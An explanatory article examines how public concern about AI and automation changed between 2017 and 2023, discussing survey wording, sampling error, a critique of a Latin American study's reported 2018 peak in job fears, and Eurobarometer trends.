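# How public concern about AI and automation changed between 2017 and 2023

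## What the surveys ask and how change is measured

Public concern about artificial intelligence (AI) and automation is the worry that people report to pollsters about machines taking over work and decisions that used to need a human. Pollsters were already asking about automation in the 1960s. Since 2017, several organisations have repeatedly asked the public about AI or robots, so we can see whether concern has grown. The period covered here starts in 2017, when most of the talk was about robots, and ends in 2023, some months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022.

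Charts can mislead about how far opinion moved in those years, because the survey questions sometimes changed too. In *Will AI Take My Job?*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) found that fear of losing jobs to machines in Latin America peaked in 2018, and they attributed the peak partly to a change in the question.

### Four meanings of "concern"

Headlines use the word "concern" for at least four different survey answers. People may expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, fear for their own job, feel more worried than excited about AI in general, or oppose its development. A person can hold one of these views without holding the others. For example, a programmer who loves the technology may expect it to put thousands of people out of work, and a pensioner with no job to lose may want AI development stopped.

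Pollsters ask societal questions about effects on everyone, such as job losses across the country, and personal questions about the respondent's own job or life. Personal questions draw far less worry. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 American adults in March 2026, included both types. Seventy per cent of adults thought AI was likely to reduce the number of job opportunities. Among those with a job, 30% were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make that job obsolete, and 48% were not concerned at all. Since 71% of white-collar workers and 73% of blue-collar workers also expected fewer opportunities, the gap is not explained by leaving retired and unemployed people out of the personal question.

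The two answers are compatible. If AI removed one job in ten, everybody who predicted a decrease would be right, and so would most of the people who felt safe. Besides covering different subjects, the questions ask for different kinds of answer, a prediction and a feeling. Still, the pattern is common. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of surveys mostly from North America and Europe, found that people are often less worried about their own jobs than about employment overall.

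Survey results on general feeling about AI depend heavily on whether the question makes people weigh concern against excitement. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reports the results of a question that does. In June 2026, 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. Quinnipiac asked about the two feelings separately and found 80% concerned and 35% excited. Those shares add up to 115%, so at least 15% of adults must have reported both feelings. Pew's 52% and Quinnipiac's 80% can therefore both be accurate for the same population.

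Opposition to AI goes further than concern, and it was less common when the Center for the Governance of AI, then at the University of Oxford, polled 2,000 American adults in June 2018. *General attitudes toward AI* reports that, after reading a short definition, 41% of respondents supported developing AI and 22% opposed it; most of the rest were neutral. Wanting AI to develop more slowly is a separate view. In May 2026, 71% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that nearly three-quarters of American adults favoured slow, heavily regulated development. Because these respondents still favoured development, counting them as opponents of AI would be a mistake.

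The measures also do not have to move together. Gallup's survey with Bentley University found that attitudes improved for two years before cooling in 2026, while the share of Pew respondents who were "more concerned" hardly changed between 2023 and 2025.

### Repeated cross-sections and panels

Each round of a repeated survey is called a wave. In a repeated cross-section, the pollster questions a new sample of people in every wave. This shows whether opinion in the population has changed, but not which individuals changed their minds. For example, a rise in the worried share from 50% to 54% could mean that four people in every hundred became worried and everyone else did not change, or that twenty became worried while sixteen stopped worrying.

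Measured concern can also rise without anyone changing their mind, because the population being surveyed changes. On a five-year chart of adults under 30, everyone who was 25 or older at the start has left the group by the end, and the 18-year-olds at the end were only 13 at the start.

A panel survey goes back to the same people, so researchers can tell whether a net change of four points came from four percent of them changing their answers or from twenty percent moving one way and sixteen percent the other. They can also check whether the people who changed their answers had lost work or started using a chatbot. However, some members drop out, often the less interested ones, and repeated questions about AI may make the rest think about it more than they otherwise would. Pew draws its respondents from a standing pool called the American Trends Panel, but its published series compares the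 share of all adults at each date, so readers can use it only as a repeated cross-section.

Under either design, surveys at two dates cannot establish what caused a change. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares about 1,500 Swiss residents surveyed in early 2022 with about 1,500 surveyed in summer 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release. Acceptance of AI fell in four of seven decision-making situations. The researchers call the fall "associated" with the boom. The comparison cannot support a stronger claim, because much else happened in those eighteen months.

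### Sampling error

Any sample differs somewhat from the population by luck. For a simple random sample, the usual margin of error is

$$\text{margin} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *p* is the share giving an answer and *n* the number of people in the sample. The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence: if a pollster drew many samples and put this margin around each result, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true figure. With 1,000 people and an answer near 50%, the margin is 3.1 percentage points.

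A change between two waves has a wider margin of error than either wave alone, because both samples have sampling error. The errors combine as squares, so two samples of 1,000 give a margin of √(3.1² + 3.1²), or about 4.4 points. A rise from 50% to 54% lies inside that margin. The true change could be anything from a fall of 0.4 points to a rise of 8.4, so the two polls are weak evidence of a rise, but they are not evidence that opinion stood still. With 2,000 people in each wave, the margin shrinks to 3.1 points, and the same rise would exceed it.

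Comparisons between groups need much more data. The gender gap is the difference between women's and men's answers to the same question. With 500 women and 500 men, the gap's margin of error is about 6.2 points. The margin for a change in the gap between two such waves is about 8.8 points, so a measured drop from ten points to four may be due to sampling error.

These margins of error are best cases. Quinnipiac's 1,397 interviews would give 2.6 points under the formula, but the university reports 3.3 because it allows for the extra uncertainty from its sampling and weighting. Many pollsters do not start from a random sample. Of the surveys that Dreksler and colleagues could classify, only 18% used a sample in which everybody had a known chance of selection. Surveys also have errors that do not come from chance, such as missing people who never answer. Gigafact's *Do most election polls have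 a higher margin of error* cites a study of 4,221 late-campaign polls whose real margin was 6 to 7 points, against the 3 that pollsters usually report. That figure does not apply directly to questions about AI, because election pollsters also have to guess who will vote.

If a pollster reaches too many politically engaged people in every wave of a survey, the resulting bias largely cancels out when the waves are compared. It no longer cancels if the pollster changes its method between waves.

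### How a trend can be false

A large sample does not correct for changes in a question's wording. Cremaschi and colleagues had 48,403 respondents over four waves, enough to make sampling error a minor concern for the region as a whole. But the 2017 question was about whether AI and robots would destroy more jobs than they create across society, while the later ones were about the respondent's own job or, in 2018, a relative's. The researchers treated the four as one harmonised question, meaning that they used differently worded questions as a single measure. Part of any change in that measure may therefore come from the wording.

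Marist Poll's *Time Machine*, a short history of American opinion, makes an even less consistent comparison. It compares a personal question from 1965, when 8% felt threatened by automation at work, with a societal one from 2025, when 56% expected AI to reduce job opportunities. The 2025 figure comes from an April Quinnipiac poll in which only 21% of employed respondents feared for their own jobs (Quinnipiac University, 2026). Comparing 8% with 21% is fairer, though the wording still differs.

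Smaller differences between surveys matter too. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 41% of employed Americans in February and March 2026 worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. Quinnipiac's figure that March was 30%. If the polls had been a year apart, the gap would have looked like an 11-point change in opinion. Quinnipiac asked about jobs becoming obsolete, which is harder to imagine than losing some hours, so wording probably accounts for some of the difference. The interview mode may account for more. Annenberg's respondents mostly answered online, while Quinnipiac's spoke to a live interviewer, and people sometimes give an interviewer the answer they think sounds acceptable. The two figures alone cannot show how much each cause contributed.

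Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) warn in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* that answers can also shift a great deal depending on what a question calls the technology and how far ahead it looks. In the 2018 Oxford survey, however, researchers randomly varied whether people read that "AI", "robots" or both needed careful management, and the answers barely differed. More than eight in ten people agreed overall, which left little room for a difference to show. The result is therefore weak evidence that the choice of term doesn't matter in questions about jobs, where opinion is more divided.

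Differences in answer options also make surveys hard to compare. CBS News (2026) found in May 2026 that 65% of Americans expected AI to decrease the number of jobs, 18% expected an increase and 17% expected no effect, with nobody recorded as unsure. A month later, Pew found 71% expecting fewer jobs, 5% more, 10% little difference and 14% not sure. Optimism did not fall that sharply in a month. Pew specified the next 20 years, which CBS did not, and some of the CBS respondents who predicted more jobs may have been guessing because they had to choose an answer.

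An analyst can produce the same distortion afterwards by dropping the "don't knows". Removing Pew's 14% from the total raises the share expecting fewer jobs from 71% to about 83%, though nobody has changed their view. If one wave includes the unsure and the next excludes them, concern will appear to surge. Cremaschi and colleagues kept only people who had answered every question used in their analysis, including the questions on politics and trust. This treats all waves alike, but people without political opinions may be missing from all of them.

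A regional or world average depends on which countries are included. In 2023 the polling firm Ipsos found that 36% of people across 31 countries thought AI was likely to replace their current job within five years. The share was 28% in Britain and the United States, and over half in Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia, Brazil and India. If every country counts equally, leaving out those five would lower the average to 33% or less. Cremaschi and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same 16 countries throughout, which meant excluding Argentina and Nicaragua.

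The meaning of a survey question can change even when its wording stays the same. In 2018 most Americans in the Oxford survey recognised virtual assistants and driverless cars as AI, but most did not think that Google Search, Google Translate or Netflix recommendations used it. People tend to stop calling a use of AI "AI" once it becomes ordinary. Since 2018, chatbots have become central to how people picture AI. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of 12,000 metaphors that Americans offered for AI, found substantial shifts in how people thought and felt about it within a year and a half.

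Whether the changing meaning of "AI" makes a trend false depends on what one wants to know. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), which reports on survey waves run in 2021 and 2023, avoids naming products that might soon be forgotten and counts people's changing understanding of the words as part of the opinion it measures. That is reasonable for tracking the public mood. But a person who was unconcerned about "AI" in 2018 and worried about it in 2023 may have kept the same opinion of voice assistants and formed a new one about something that did not exist in 2018.

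### The main survey series

Most of the evidence on change comes from the survey series below. Dreksler and colleagues describe several of them and rightly complain that few pollsters have asked the same question for long.

| Series | Where | Years | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latinobarómetro | Latin America | 2017, 2018, 2020, 2023 | Jobs lost to robots or AI |
| Eurobarometer | European Union | From 2017, at intervals | Views of robots and AI |
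| World Risk Poll | Worldwide | 2019, 2021 | Whether AI will mostly help or harm |
| Ipsos | About 30 countries | 2021, 2023, 2024 | Nervousness about AI products; jobs |
| YouGov | Britain; United States | From 2019; from 2021 | Automation of one's own type of work |
| British government trackers | Britain | 2019–2022; 2021–2023 | Effects and risks of AI |
| MeMo:KI | Germany | 2020–2024, monthly | Risks, benefits and uses of AI |
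| Pew Research Center | United States | 2021–2026, yearly | Concern against excitement |
| Quinnipiac University | United States | 2023, 2025, 2026 | Fear for one's own job |

Only Latinobarómetro and Eurobarometer have data going back to 2017. The other surveys began later, several of them shortly before ChatGPT's release, so there is much more evidence from the end of the period than from its start.

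## Fear of losing jobs to robots in Latin America, 2017 to 2023

Latinobarómetro, a polling organisation based in Chile, has surveyed Latin Americans since 1995, mostly about democracy, the economy and trust in institutions. It carried out 20,200 interviews in 18 countries between 22 June and 28 August 2017 (Latinobarómetro, 2017). In the next wave it carried out 20,204, also in 18 countries (Latinobarómetro, *Chile Latinobarometer 2018*, 2018). It included questions about robots and jobs in both waves, and again in 2020 and 2023.

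Only the 2020 and 2023 waves of Latinobarómetro are similar enough to compare. Between them, the share of people who expected robots to take their job rose by about two percentage points. Cremaschi and colleagues analysed all four waves in a paper published in October 2025 in the proceedings of an AI ethics conference. They reported that fear of losing jobs to machines peaked in 2018, fell sharply by 2020 and recovered a little by 2023. Most of that pattern is unreliable, because the 2018 peak does not appear in Latinobarómetro's own data for the question they describe, and the survey switched from a question about society to a personal one between 2017 and 2020.

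The analysis includes 48,403 people, or about 12,100 per wave. A full wave has about 20,200 interviews, roughly 18,000 of them in the 16 countries studied. If the 2020 and 2023 waves were of similar size, limiting the analysis to people with complete answers excluded about a third of those interviewed in these countries. A single political question can exclude many people. In Argentina, which is not among the 16 countries, 19% of respondents in the 2023 wave did not place themselves on the left-right scale (Latinobarómetro, 2023). The study's percentages therefore describe the more opinionated part of the population.

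### Four questions treated as one

Cremaschi and colleagues describe the questions behind their harmonised measure as follows.

| Wave | Question | Whose jobs | Machines | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Will they reduce more jobs than they create? | Everyone's | AI and robots | None |
| 2018 | Will they take your job or a family member's? | One's own or a relative's | Robots | None given |
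| 2020 | Will they take away your workplace? | One's own | Robots | Within 10 years |
| 2023 | Will they take your job? | One's own | Robots | In 10 years' time |

The researchers call these questions "conceptually equivalent" and describe the differences in wording as slight. But the survey switched from a question about society in 2017 to personal questions in the later waves, and people usually express far less worry when asked about themselves.

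The range of machines covered by the question also changed. In 2017 it included artificial intelligence and robots, but from 2018 on, according to the researchers, it included only robots. This matters most for 2023, the first wave after ChatGPT's release. A translator who expected to lose her work to a chatbot might have correctly answered that no robot would take it. So although the paper's title is about AI, its 2023 figures may miss fears about the kind of AI that had been in the news for months.

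The 2020 and 2023 questions look nearly the same. "Workplace" is probably a literal translation of *puesto de trabajo*, an ordinary Spanish term for a job. But the wording for both years comes from the researchers' short English summaries, and their summary of the 2018 question differs from the question in Latinobarómetro's data file. The 2020 and 2023 questions could also differ slightly in ways the summaries don't show.

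### The answers in each wave

Cremaschi and colleagues divide respondents into four groups by their circumstances and their political and economic outlook, and give the full answers separately for each group. The table shows the lowest and highest figures among those groups. The last column adds the two kinds of agreement within each group.

| Wave | Strongly disagree | Disagree | Agree | Strongly agree | All who agree |
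|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3–5% | 18–21% | 45–50% | 26–30% | 74–79% |
| 2018 | 0% | 15–18% | 68–70% | 14–17% | 83–85% |
| 2020 | 12–14% | 37–45% | 31–35% | 11–13% | 42–48% |
| 2023 | 12–15% | 37–43% | 30–34% | 15–17% | 45–49% |

An earlier Inter-American Development Bank analysis of the same 2017 survey wave found a similar result. *Instituciones, comercio exponencial y equidad en la era de los algoritmos* reports that 72% of Latin Americans expected AI and robotics to eliminate more jobs than they would create, slightly below the study's 74–79%. The difference could arise if the bank counted people who gave no answer and the study did not. If 5% had given no answer, for instance, 72% of all respondents would be 76% of those who answered.

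The bank also reported that 76% thought new technologies put "our jobs" at risk. People probably took "our jobs" to mean the jobs of Latin Americans in general, since about as many agreed when asked about jobs across society.

In 2017, 28% strongly agreed, the highest figure of any wave, while no more than 5% of any group strongly disagreed. Cremaschi and colleagues see early polarisation in the 28%, but most people were on the pessimistic side. "Polarisation" better describes the later waves, in which strong agreement and strong disagreement were about equally common.

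By 2020 agreement had fallen about 30 points from its 2017 level, but the change of question would by itself produce a drop of that size. In the American poll by Quinnipiac University described earlier, answers to the societal and personal questions were 40 points apart. Fear in Latin America may have fallen or even risen between 2017 and 2020, but nobody can separate a real change from the effect of the new wording.

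### The 2018 peak

The 2018 figures are the strangest in the series. That year, 83.6% of all respondents expected robots to take a job in their family (69.3% agreed and 14.3% strongly agreed), and nobody strongly disagreed. Two years later, the share who expected this had almost halved.

Cremaschi and colleagues think that the mention of relatives inflated the answers, and they also point to media attention, but the peak they are explaining does not appear in the original data. Mentioning relatives could plausibly raise concern, since somebody with a secure job may have a brother who drives a lorry, and the more relatives people consider, the more likely it is that at least one is vulnerable.

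The public data file for 2018, as documented by Latinobarómetro (2021), contains the robot question under the code P61N. Respondents did not state how far they agreed with anything. They chose between "no" and three dates:

| Answer in 2018 | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| I don't think robots will take my job | 8,776 | 43.4% |
| Yes, within 1 year | 1,160 | 5.7% |
| Yes, within 5 years | 1,989 | 9.8% |
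| Yes, in 10 years or more | 6,107 | 30.2% |
| Don't know or no answer | 2,172 | 10.8% |

Across the three dates, 9,256 people, or 45.8%, expected to lose their job to a robot. Counting everyone who gave no answer as afraid would raise the share to 56.6%, still 27 points below the study's figure.

Leaving out countries and incomplete interviews cannot explain the gap either. If 2018 contributed a quarter of the study's respondents, about 12,100 people, then a rate of 83.6% would mean about 10,100 of them were fearful. Only 9,256 people in the whole file said yes, and that count includes respondents from Argentina and Nicaragua and those the researchers dropped for skipping another question.

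The 83.6% figure for 2018 is not a misprint, because it fits the combined result that Cremaschi and colleagues report. Across all four waves, they find that 63.1% of respondents agree or strongly agree. Averaging the waves gives about 63% if the 2018 share is 83.6%, but only about 55% if it is 51%, the share in the public file once unanswered cases are removed. So the researchers' working data did contain the high 2018 answers. They write that they recoded answers into consistent categories, but they do not explain how they converted a choice between dates into a degree of agreement.

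It is also unclear from the file whether interviewers mentioned relatives. The question's truncated label reads "take your job or someone in your", which matches the researchers' description, but the literal question recorded beneath it is only whether robots will take "your job". Whichever version interviewers read out, 45.8% said yes, so the mention of relatives did not produce a figure above 80%.

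The cause of the discrepancy remains unknown. The study's numbers may come from a different question in the same survey, but none of three other questions fits. Interviewers in 2018 read out some statements with a four-point scale of agreement. According to Latinobarómetro, 14.5% strongly agreed that society should limit the replacement of humans by robots, even when robots are cheaper and more efficient, while 37.3% agreed, 31.9% disagreed and 9.1% strongly disagreed. The share strongly agreeing is close to the study's 14.3%, but the other shares are far from the study's. On feeling safe in public transport without a driver, 4.4% strongly agreed, 18.2% agreed, and 72% disagreed or strongly disagreed. The third question, about how to make technology good for employment, had five options instead of a scale of agreement. The most popular was to get everyone speaking English, with 36%, ahead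 of a universal income, with 20%.

Other researchers using the 2018 data found figures far below 84%. BID's institute for regional integration, INTAL, helped design this part of the survey. Its own analysis, *El nuevo factor del comercio* (2019) by Ana Inés Basco and Paula Garnero, reports that 46% expected robots to take their job at some point, and its breakdown by date matches the file.

An economics thesis from Ecuador, *El temor a la automatización en América Latina* (Salazar Santamaría, 2021), also comes close. It found that 52% of 13,102 people did not feel threatened by automation and 48% did. It gives the question as "Do you feel threatened by automation?", presumably a paraphrase. The thesis leaves out Venezuela and retired people, and it replaces missing answers with the most common one. For the robot question, that was "no", at 43.4%. Adding the 10.8% without an answer would raise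 it to 54.2%, so 52% is about what one would expect.

A 2018 survey by the polling firm Ipsos, working with the World Economic Forum, provides a check on Latinobarómetro's results. Ipsos asked people in 26 countries whether automation put their current job at risk. The Spanish news site Newsbook (2019) reported that 39% thought so in both Brazil and Mexico, against 30% worldwide. The highest figure it listed for any country was 49%, in India. Ipsos worded its question differently, without the option of "10 years or more", so a somewhat lower result than Latinobarómetro's is unsurprising. But an average of 84% across 16 countries in the same year would be very hard to reconcile with the Ipsos figures.

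On this evidence, the better estimate for 2018 is 46% of all respondents, or 51% of those who gave an answer, and the peak should not count as a finding about public opinion. The problem also affects the study's results on which people worried in 2018, because they use the same recoded answers.

Although the share of Latin Americans who feared losing their own job was low, people in the region generally did not view robots positively, according to *Trust and beliefs about robots in Latin America* (Marroquin and Saravia, 2022), which uses the same survey wave. INTAL found that only 11% would put their savings in a bank where intelligent robots chose the investments, and 52% wanted limits on replacing humans. Many people evidently disliked robots, or wanted to limit their use for the sake of others, without expecting to be replaced themselves.

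### From 2018 to 2023

With the public figure in place of the study's, the trend on personal questions looks almost flat, at 51% of those who answered in 2018, 42–48% in 2020 and 45–49% in 2023. The apparent dip is weak evidence of a decline because the questions differed. The last option in 2018 was "10 years or more", which could include both people who expected to lose their job in 2028 and people who expected to lose it in 2048. The 2020 question asked whether robots would take their job within ten years, so only the first group would have agreed.

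Of the people who answered in 2018, 17% expected to lose their job within five years and another 34% in ten years or more. If everyone in the second group meant more than ten years, the figure comparable with 2020 would be 17%, and fear would have more than doubled in two years. The figure would be 51% if they all meant exactly ten years, and fear would have fallen slightly. The comparable figure is probably somewhere between the two, but the data do not allow a closer estimate. The question format may also have affected the results, since people tend to agree with statements that an interviewer reads out, and in 2018 they could simply answer "no".

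The comparison between 2020 and 2023 is much better. Total agreement rose in three of the study's four groups, from 42% to 45%, from 45% to 49% and from 47% to 48%, and stayed at 48% in the other. If the groups were equally large, the average rose from 45.5% to 47.5%.

For simple random samples of 12,100 people, the margin of error on a change between two waves is about 1.3 points, so a rise of two points would just exceed it. But household surveys like Latinobarómetro usually interview several people in the same neighbourhood, who tend to resemble one another, and this widens the margin. The published percentages are also rounded, which can shift each total by as much as a point. Fear most likely rose slightly, but it is quite possible that it didn't change. Cremaschi and colleagues write that fear of automation is "resurging", which is too strong a word for a change this small and uncertain.

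Strong agreement changed more clearly, rising by four points in all four groups: from 11% to 15%, from 13% to 17%, from 11% to 15% and from 12% to 16%. Sampling error is unlikely to explain this, since the margin is only about one point for simple random samples. Milder agreement fell in three groups and stayed level in the fourth. The share of Latin Americans who expected a robot to take their job stayed about the same, but more of them felt sure of it.

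Some of this could still come from the questionnaire's wording. "Take away your workplace" and "take your job" may differ in force as well as meaning, and blunter wording can draw stronger answers. The starting point was also unusual, because in 2020 the pandemic had closed workplaces across the region and moved some work online. People who had just lost a job to a lockdown may have given robots either more or less thought than they would have in another year. Two comparable waves are too few to show whether the 2020 answers were typical.

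### Differences between countries

Cremaschi and colleagues report that unusually many people in Brazil chose the two extreme answers. In Venezuela and Paraguay, fear was high in 2017 and 2018 and had clearly declined by 2020. They report that in most of the other countries, concern was high in 2018, dipped in 2020 and rebounded modestly in 2023.

These descriptions have the same problems as the regional trend. A U-shape needs a high starting point, and for most countries that point is the 2018 figure. Venezuela and Paraguay were high in 2017, when interviewers asked about jobs in general, and lower in 2020, when they asked about the respondent's own job. Agreement across the region fell by about 30 points over the same period, so the declines in these two countries need a local explanation only if they were much steeper. The researchers suggest that talk of automation may have matured or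 faded there, but they offer no evidence that this happened more in these countries than elsewhere.

Brazil's pattern is more interesting because it does not depend on comparing different questions. Within a single wave, Brazilians answered the same question as everyone else, translated into Portuguese, and more of them took strong positions on both sides. The researchers see this as a sign of entrenched divisions over automation, but it may equally reflect how Brazilians use scales of agreement or how the translated options sounded. Comparing Brazil's answers on unrelated topics would help to decide between these explanations. The researchers also report large shares strongly disagreeing in Brazil "across all waves", which contradicts their report that nobody in any country strongly disagreed in 2018.

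The Ecuadorian thesis compares countries in 2018 without using the recoded figures. The share of people who felt threatened by automation was highest in El Salvador, at 69%, and lowest in Nicaragua, at 29%. It was near 50% in Brazil, Argentina, Mexico, Costa Rica, Colombia, Bolivia, Peru and Panama. Brazil was not exceptional on this measure, though a yes-or-no answer cannot show how strongly people hold their views.

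Forty points between El Salvador and Nicaragua sounds like a great deal, yet the country a person lived in said little about that person's answer. Salazar Santamaría estimated how much of the variation in fear lay between countries, using a model that splits the variation into a part between countries and a part between people in the same country:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{countries}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{countries}} + \pi^2/3} = \frac{0.144}{0.144 + 3.290} \approx 0.04$$

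Here σ² is the variance between countries, and π²/3 is the variance between individuals that this type of model assumes. A value of 0 would mean that countries did not differ, and a value of 1 would mean that everyone in a country gave the same answer. The result of 0.04 means that 96% of the variation was between people in the same country. El Salvador and Nicaragua were outliers, but most countries had similar results, and people within nearly every country disagreed.

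The study by Cremaschi and colleagues supports this. It used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing about a person reduces the uncertainty about another. In every wave, country was more informative about people's answers than any personal characteristic. It was about 20 times as informative as the best personal characteristic in 2020, and about 10 times in 2023. Even at its most informative, country removed only a few per cent of the uncertainty about how somebody would answer.

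The thesis also concludes that people in richer and more globalised countries were less afraid, but this result is doubtful. Its six models each add a different national characteristic, such as income per head or school enrolment. In five of them, the other estimates, including the constant, are identical except that the figure for age differs by one in its last digit. If any of those characteristics had explained differences between countries, adding it should have changed the constant at least slightly.

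### Workers, the poor and the retired in 2018

In INTAL's analysis, 53% of people working in manufacturing, mining and quarrying expected a robot to take their job sooner or later, seven points above the regional average. Machines had been replacing workers in these industries for decades, so their answers may draw on experience. The share of people who thought robots would not take their job rose with schooling, from 40% of those with basic education to 43% of those with secondary and 49% of those with higher education. Two-thirds of all respondents believed their education would prepare them for the work of the future.

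Among people in a very bad economic position, 35% expected to lose their job to a robot, compared with 46% in the region as a whole. Another 38% were confident of keeping their job, and 27% gave no answer. This group was less likely than the region as a whole to express either confidence or fear because so many of its members had no opinion. Any study that drops unanswered questions, as Cremaschi and colleagues did, loses more of these people than of the well-off. Comparing only those who remain can then make a group in which fewer people expressed fear look about as fearful as the rest. Among the very poor who did answer, 48% expected to lose their job to a robot, almost the same as the 51% among all those who answered across the region.

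INTAL reports that 38% of people over 65 did not expect to lose their job to a robot and that 20% gave no answer, so about 42% must have said yes. This is odd, because many people of that age have retired and many of the rest would not be working ten years later. INTAL's summary presents the 46% figure as the view of Latin Americans who work, but the data file shows that interviewers asked all 20,204 respondents and recorded nobody as "not applicable". A retired person who said yes must have been thinking of a former occupation, their children, or workers in general. Answers to the personal question can therefore include some of the broader worry that a societal question measures. The same applies to the 2020 and 2023 waves if Latinobarómetro again asked everyone.

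## European and worldwide polls that repeated the same questions

Latinobarómetro asked about jobs across society only in 2017, so its data cannot show how Latin Americans' answers to that question changed. Pollsters for the Eurobarometer, the European Union's official opinion survey, asked Europeans in 2017 and 2024 whether they agreed with the same two statements about robots, AI and jobs. Agreement fell by eight percentage points on one and six on the other. Ipsos asked a different question and found a change in the opposite direction. Across about 30 countries, the share of people who said AI products make them nervous rose by 11 to 13 points between late 2021 and mid-2023, then barely moved over the next two years.

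### Falling enthusiasm for robots, 2012 to 2017

Europeans were already growing less positive about robots before 2017. Gnambs and Appel, in *Are robots becoming unpopular?* (2019), compared the Eurobarometer waves of March 2012, December 2014 and March 2017, which together covered 80,396 people in 27 countries. Interviewers spoke to respondents face to face, first describing a robot as a machine that can help with everyday tasks without constant guidance, such as a co-worker on the factory floor or a robot cleaner.

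The researchers combined three answers into a score from 0 to 9: a person's general view of robots, whether robots are good for society because they help people, and whether they are necessary for work that is too hard or dangerous for humans. The average score fell from 6.20 in 2012 to 6.01 in 2014 and 5.79 in 2017. To judge whether a fall of 0.41 is a lot, they divided it by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores spread around the average:

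$$d = \frac{5.79 - 6.20}{1.93} \approx -0.21$$

Gnambs and Appel treat 0.20 as a small change and 0.30 as a moderate one. If the scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.21 means that a random person from the 2012 sample viewed robots more favourably than a random person from the 2017 sample about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if nothing had changed. The average in 2017 was still well above 4.5, the middle of the scale.

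Changes in the make-up of the population do not explain the fall. When the researchers compared people of the same gender, age, education and employment status, the fall was 0.44 points, slightly more than the raw figure.

Interviewers also asked how comfortable people would feel with particular uses of robots, again on a scale from 0 to 9.

| Use | 2012 | 2014 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot assisting you at work | 5.09 | 5.00 | 4.17 |
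| A robot operating on you | 2.90 | 2.99 | 3.19 |
| Robots as help and company for elderly or infirm people | Not asked | 3.44 | 3.34 |
| Travelling in a driverless car | Not asked | 2.71 | 2.87 |

Comfort with robots at work fell by 0.92 points, or 0.30 standard deviations, and nearly all of that fall came after 2014. But over the same years people became slightly more comfortable with robot surgery and driverless cars, though they were still much less comfortable with either than with a robot colleague.

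On average over the three waves, white-collar workers viewed robots slightly more favourably than manual workers (by 0.08 standard deviations) and people without a job (by 0.07). These averages do not show whether manual workers, whose jobs were more exposed to automation, changed their views faster than white-collar workers did.

The general score fell by 0.41 standard deviations in Sweden and 0.28 in Denmark, and hardly changed in Italy or Portugal. This brought the most enthusiastic countries closer to the rest, although Swedes and Danes were still well above the European average in 2017.

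Some of the fall in the general score may come from a change in wording. Gnambs and Appel quote a question about "robots", but *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021), a study by researchers at Google and Ipsos, describes the 61% positive result from 2017 as a view of AI and robots together. If interviewers added AI to the question that year, people may have been judging something broader than before. That would not explain the larger fall in the score for robots at work, because the quoted question on that topic mentions only robots.

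By 2017, Europeans' comfort with robots at work had just dropped sharply, so a later fall in worry could partly be a return to the attitudes of a few years earlier.

### The same statements in 2017 and 2024

The polling company Verian interviewed 26,415 people in the 27 EU member states between 25 April and 22 May 2024. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2024) gives the results and the change since March 2017 for several statements. The 2017 column below is the 2024 result minus that change.

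| Statement about robots and AI | Agreed in 2017 | Agreed in 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More jobs will disappear than new jobs will be created | 74% | 66% | −8 |
| They steal people's jobs | 72% | 66% | −6 |
| They require careful management | 88% | 84% | −4 |
| They are a good thing for society | 68% | 63% | −5 |

The two job statements are easy to confuse because agreement with both ended at 66%. Agreement that robots and AI steal jobs fell from 72% to 66%. Agreement that more jobs will disappear than appear, the statement closest to Latinobarómetro's 2017 question, fell further, from 74% to 66%.

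With more than 26,000 interviews in the later wave and a similar number in the earlier one, sampling error is a minor concern.

Almost all of the fall in agreement was in strong agreement. The share who "totally" agreed dropped by seven points on both job statements, to 30% and 28%, while milder agreement changed by no more than about a point. In Latin America, strong agreement rose by four points between 2020 and 2023, though the question there was about the respondent's own job.

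The European fall may overstate how much worry about jobs declined, because agreement dropped on all four statements, including the favourable one about society and the fairly neutral one about careful management. Respondents in 2024 may have been less inclined to agree with any statement an interviewer read out. If that lowered agreement by four or five points, between one and four points of the fall would be specific to jobs. The published percentages are also consistent with Europeans worrying less about jobs and, separately, coming to think less well of the technology.

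Answers to another set of questions did become more negative. The share of Europeans who thought the latest digital technologies had a positive impact on the economy fell from 75% in 2017 to 62% in 2024, and the share who saw a negative impact rose from 13% to 23%. The share who saw a positive impact also fell from 64% to 56% for society and from 67% to 62% for their own quality of life. But in 2024 the interviewers first read an introduction, absent in 2017, that mentioned ChatGPT and the use of AI to monitor and evaluate workers. Hearing about automated monitoring could easily make people less positive, so the comparison probably overstates the change.

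The Commission's figure for overall opinion is no more reliable as a trend. In 2024, 62% had a positive view, one point more than in 2017, and 32% had a negative view, two points more. Both rose because fewer people answered "don't know". However, the 2024 question was about robots and AI "in the workplace", while the earlier one was about people's general view of them, so the similar results are only weak evidence that opinion was stable.

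### Germany's share of the European fall

The share of people who believed that more jobs would disappear than appear fell in 25 of the 27 countries. It fell by 19 points in Germany, 16 in Malta, and 15 in Spain and the Netherlands. It rose by five points in Belgium and two in Slovakia.

The EU average is weighted by population, and nearly a fifth of EU residents live in Germany, so Germany alone accounts for about 3.5 of the eight points. Across the other 26 countries together, the fall was still roughly five points, but Germany is the first place to look for the causes of the decline.

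In 2024, 80% of people in Greece expected a net loss of jobs, as did 79% in Slovakia and 77% in Cyprus, compared with 53% in Germany, 48% in the Netherlands and 45% in Denmark. Denmark had the highest share of people with a positive view of robots and AI in the workplace, at 86%, compared with 48% in both Greece and Portugal.

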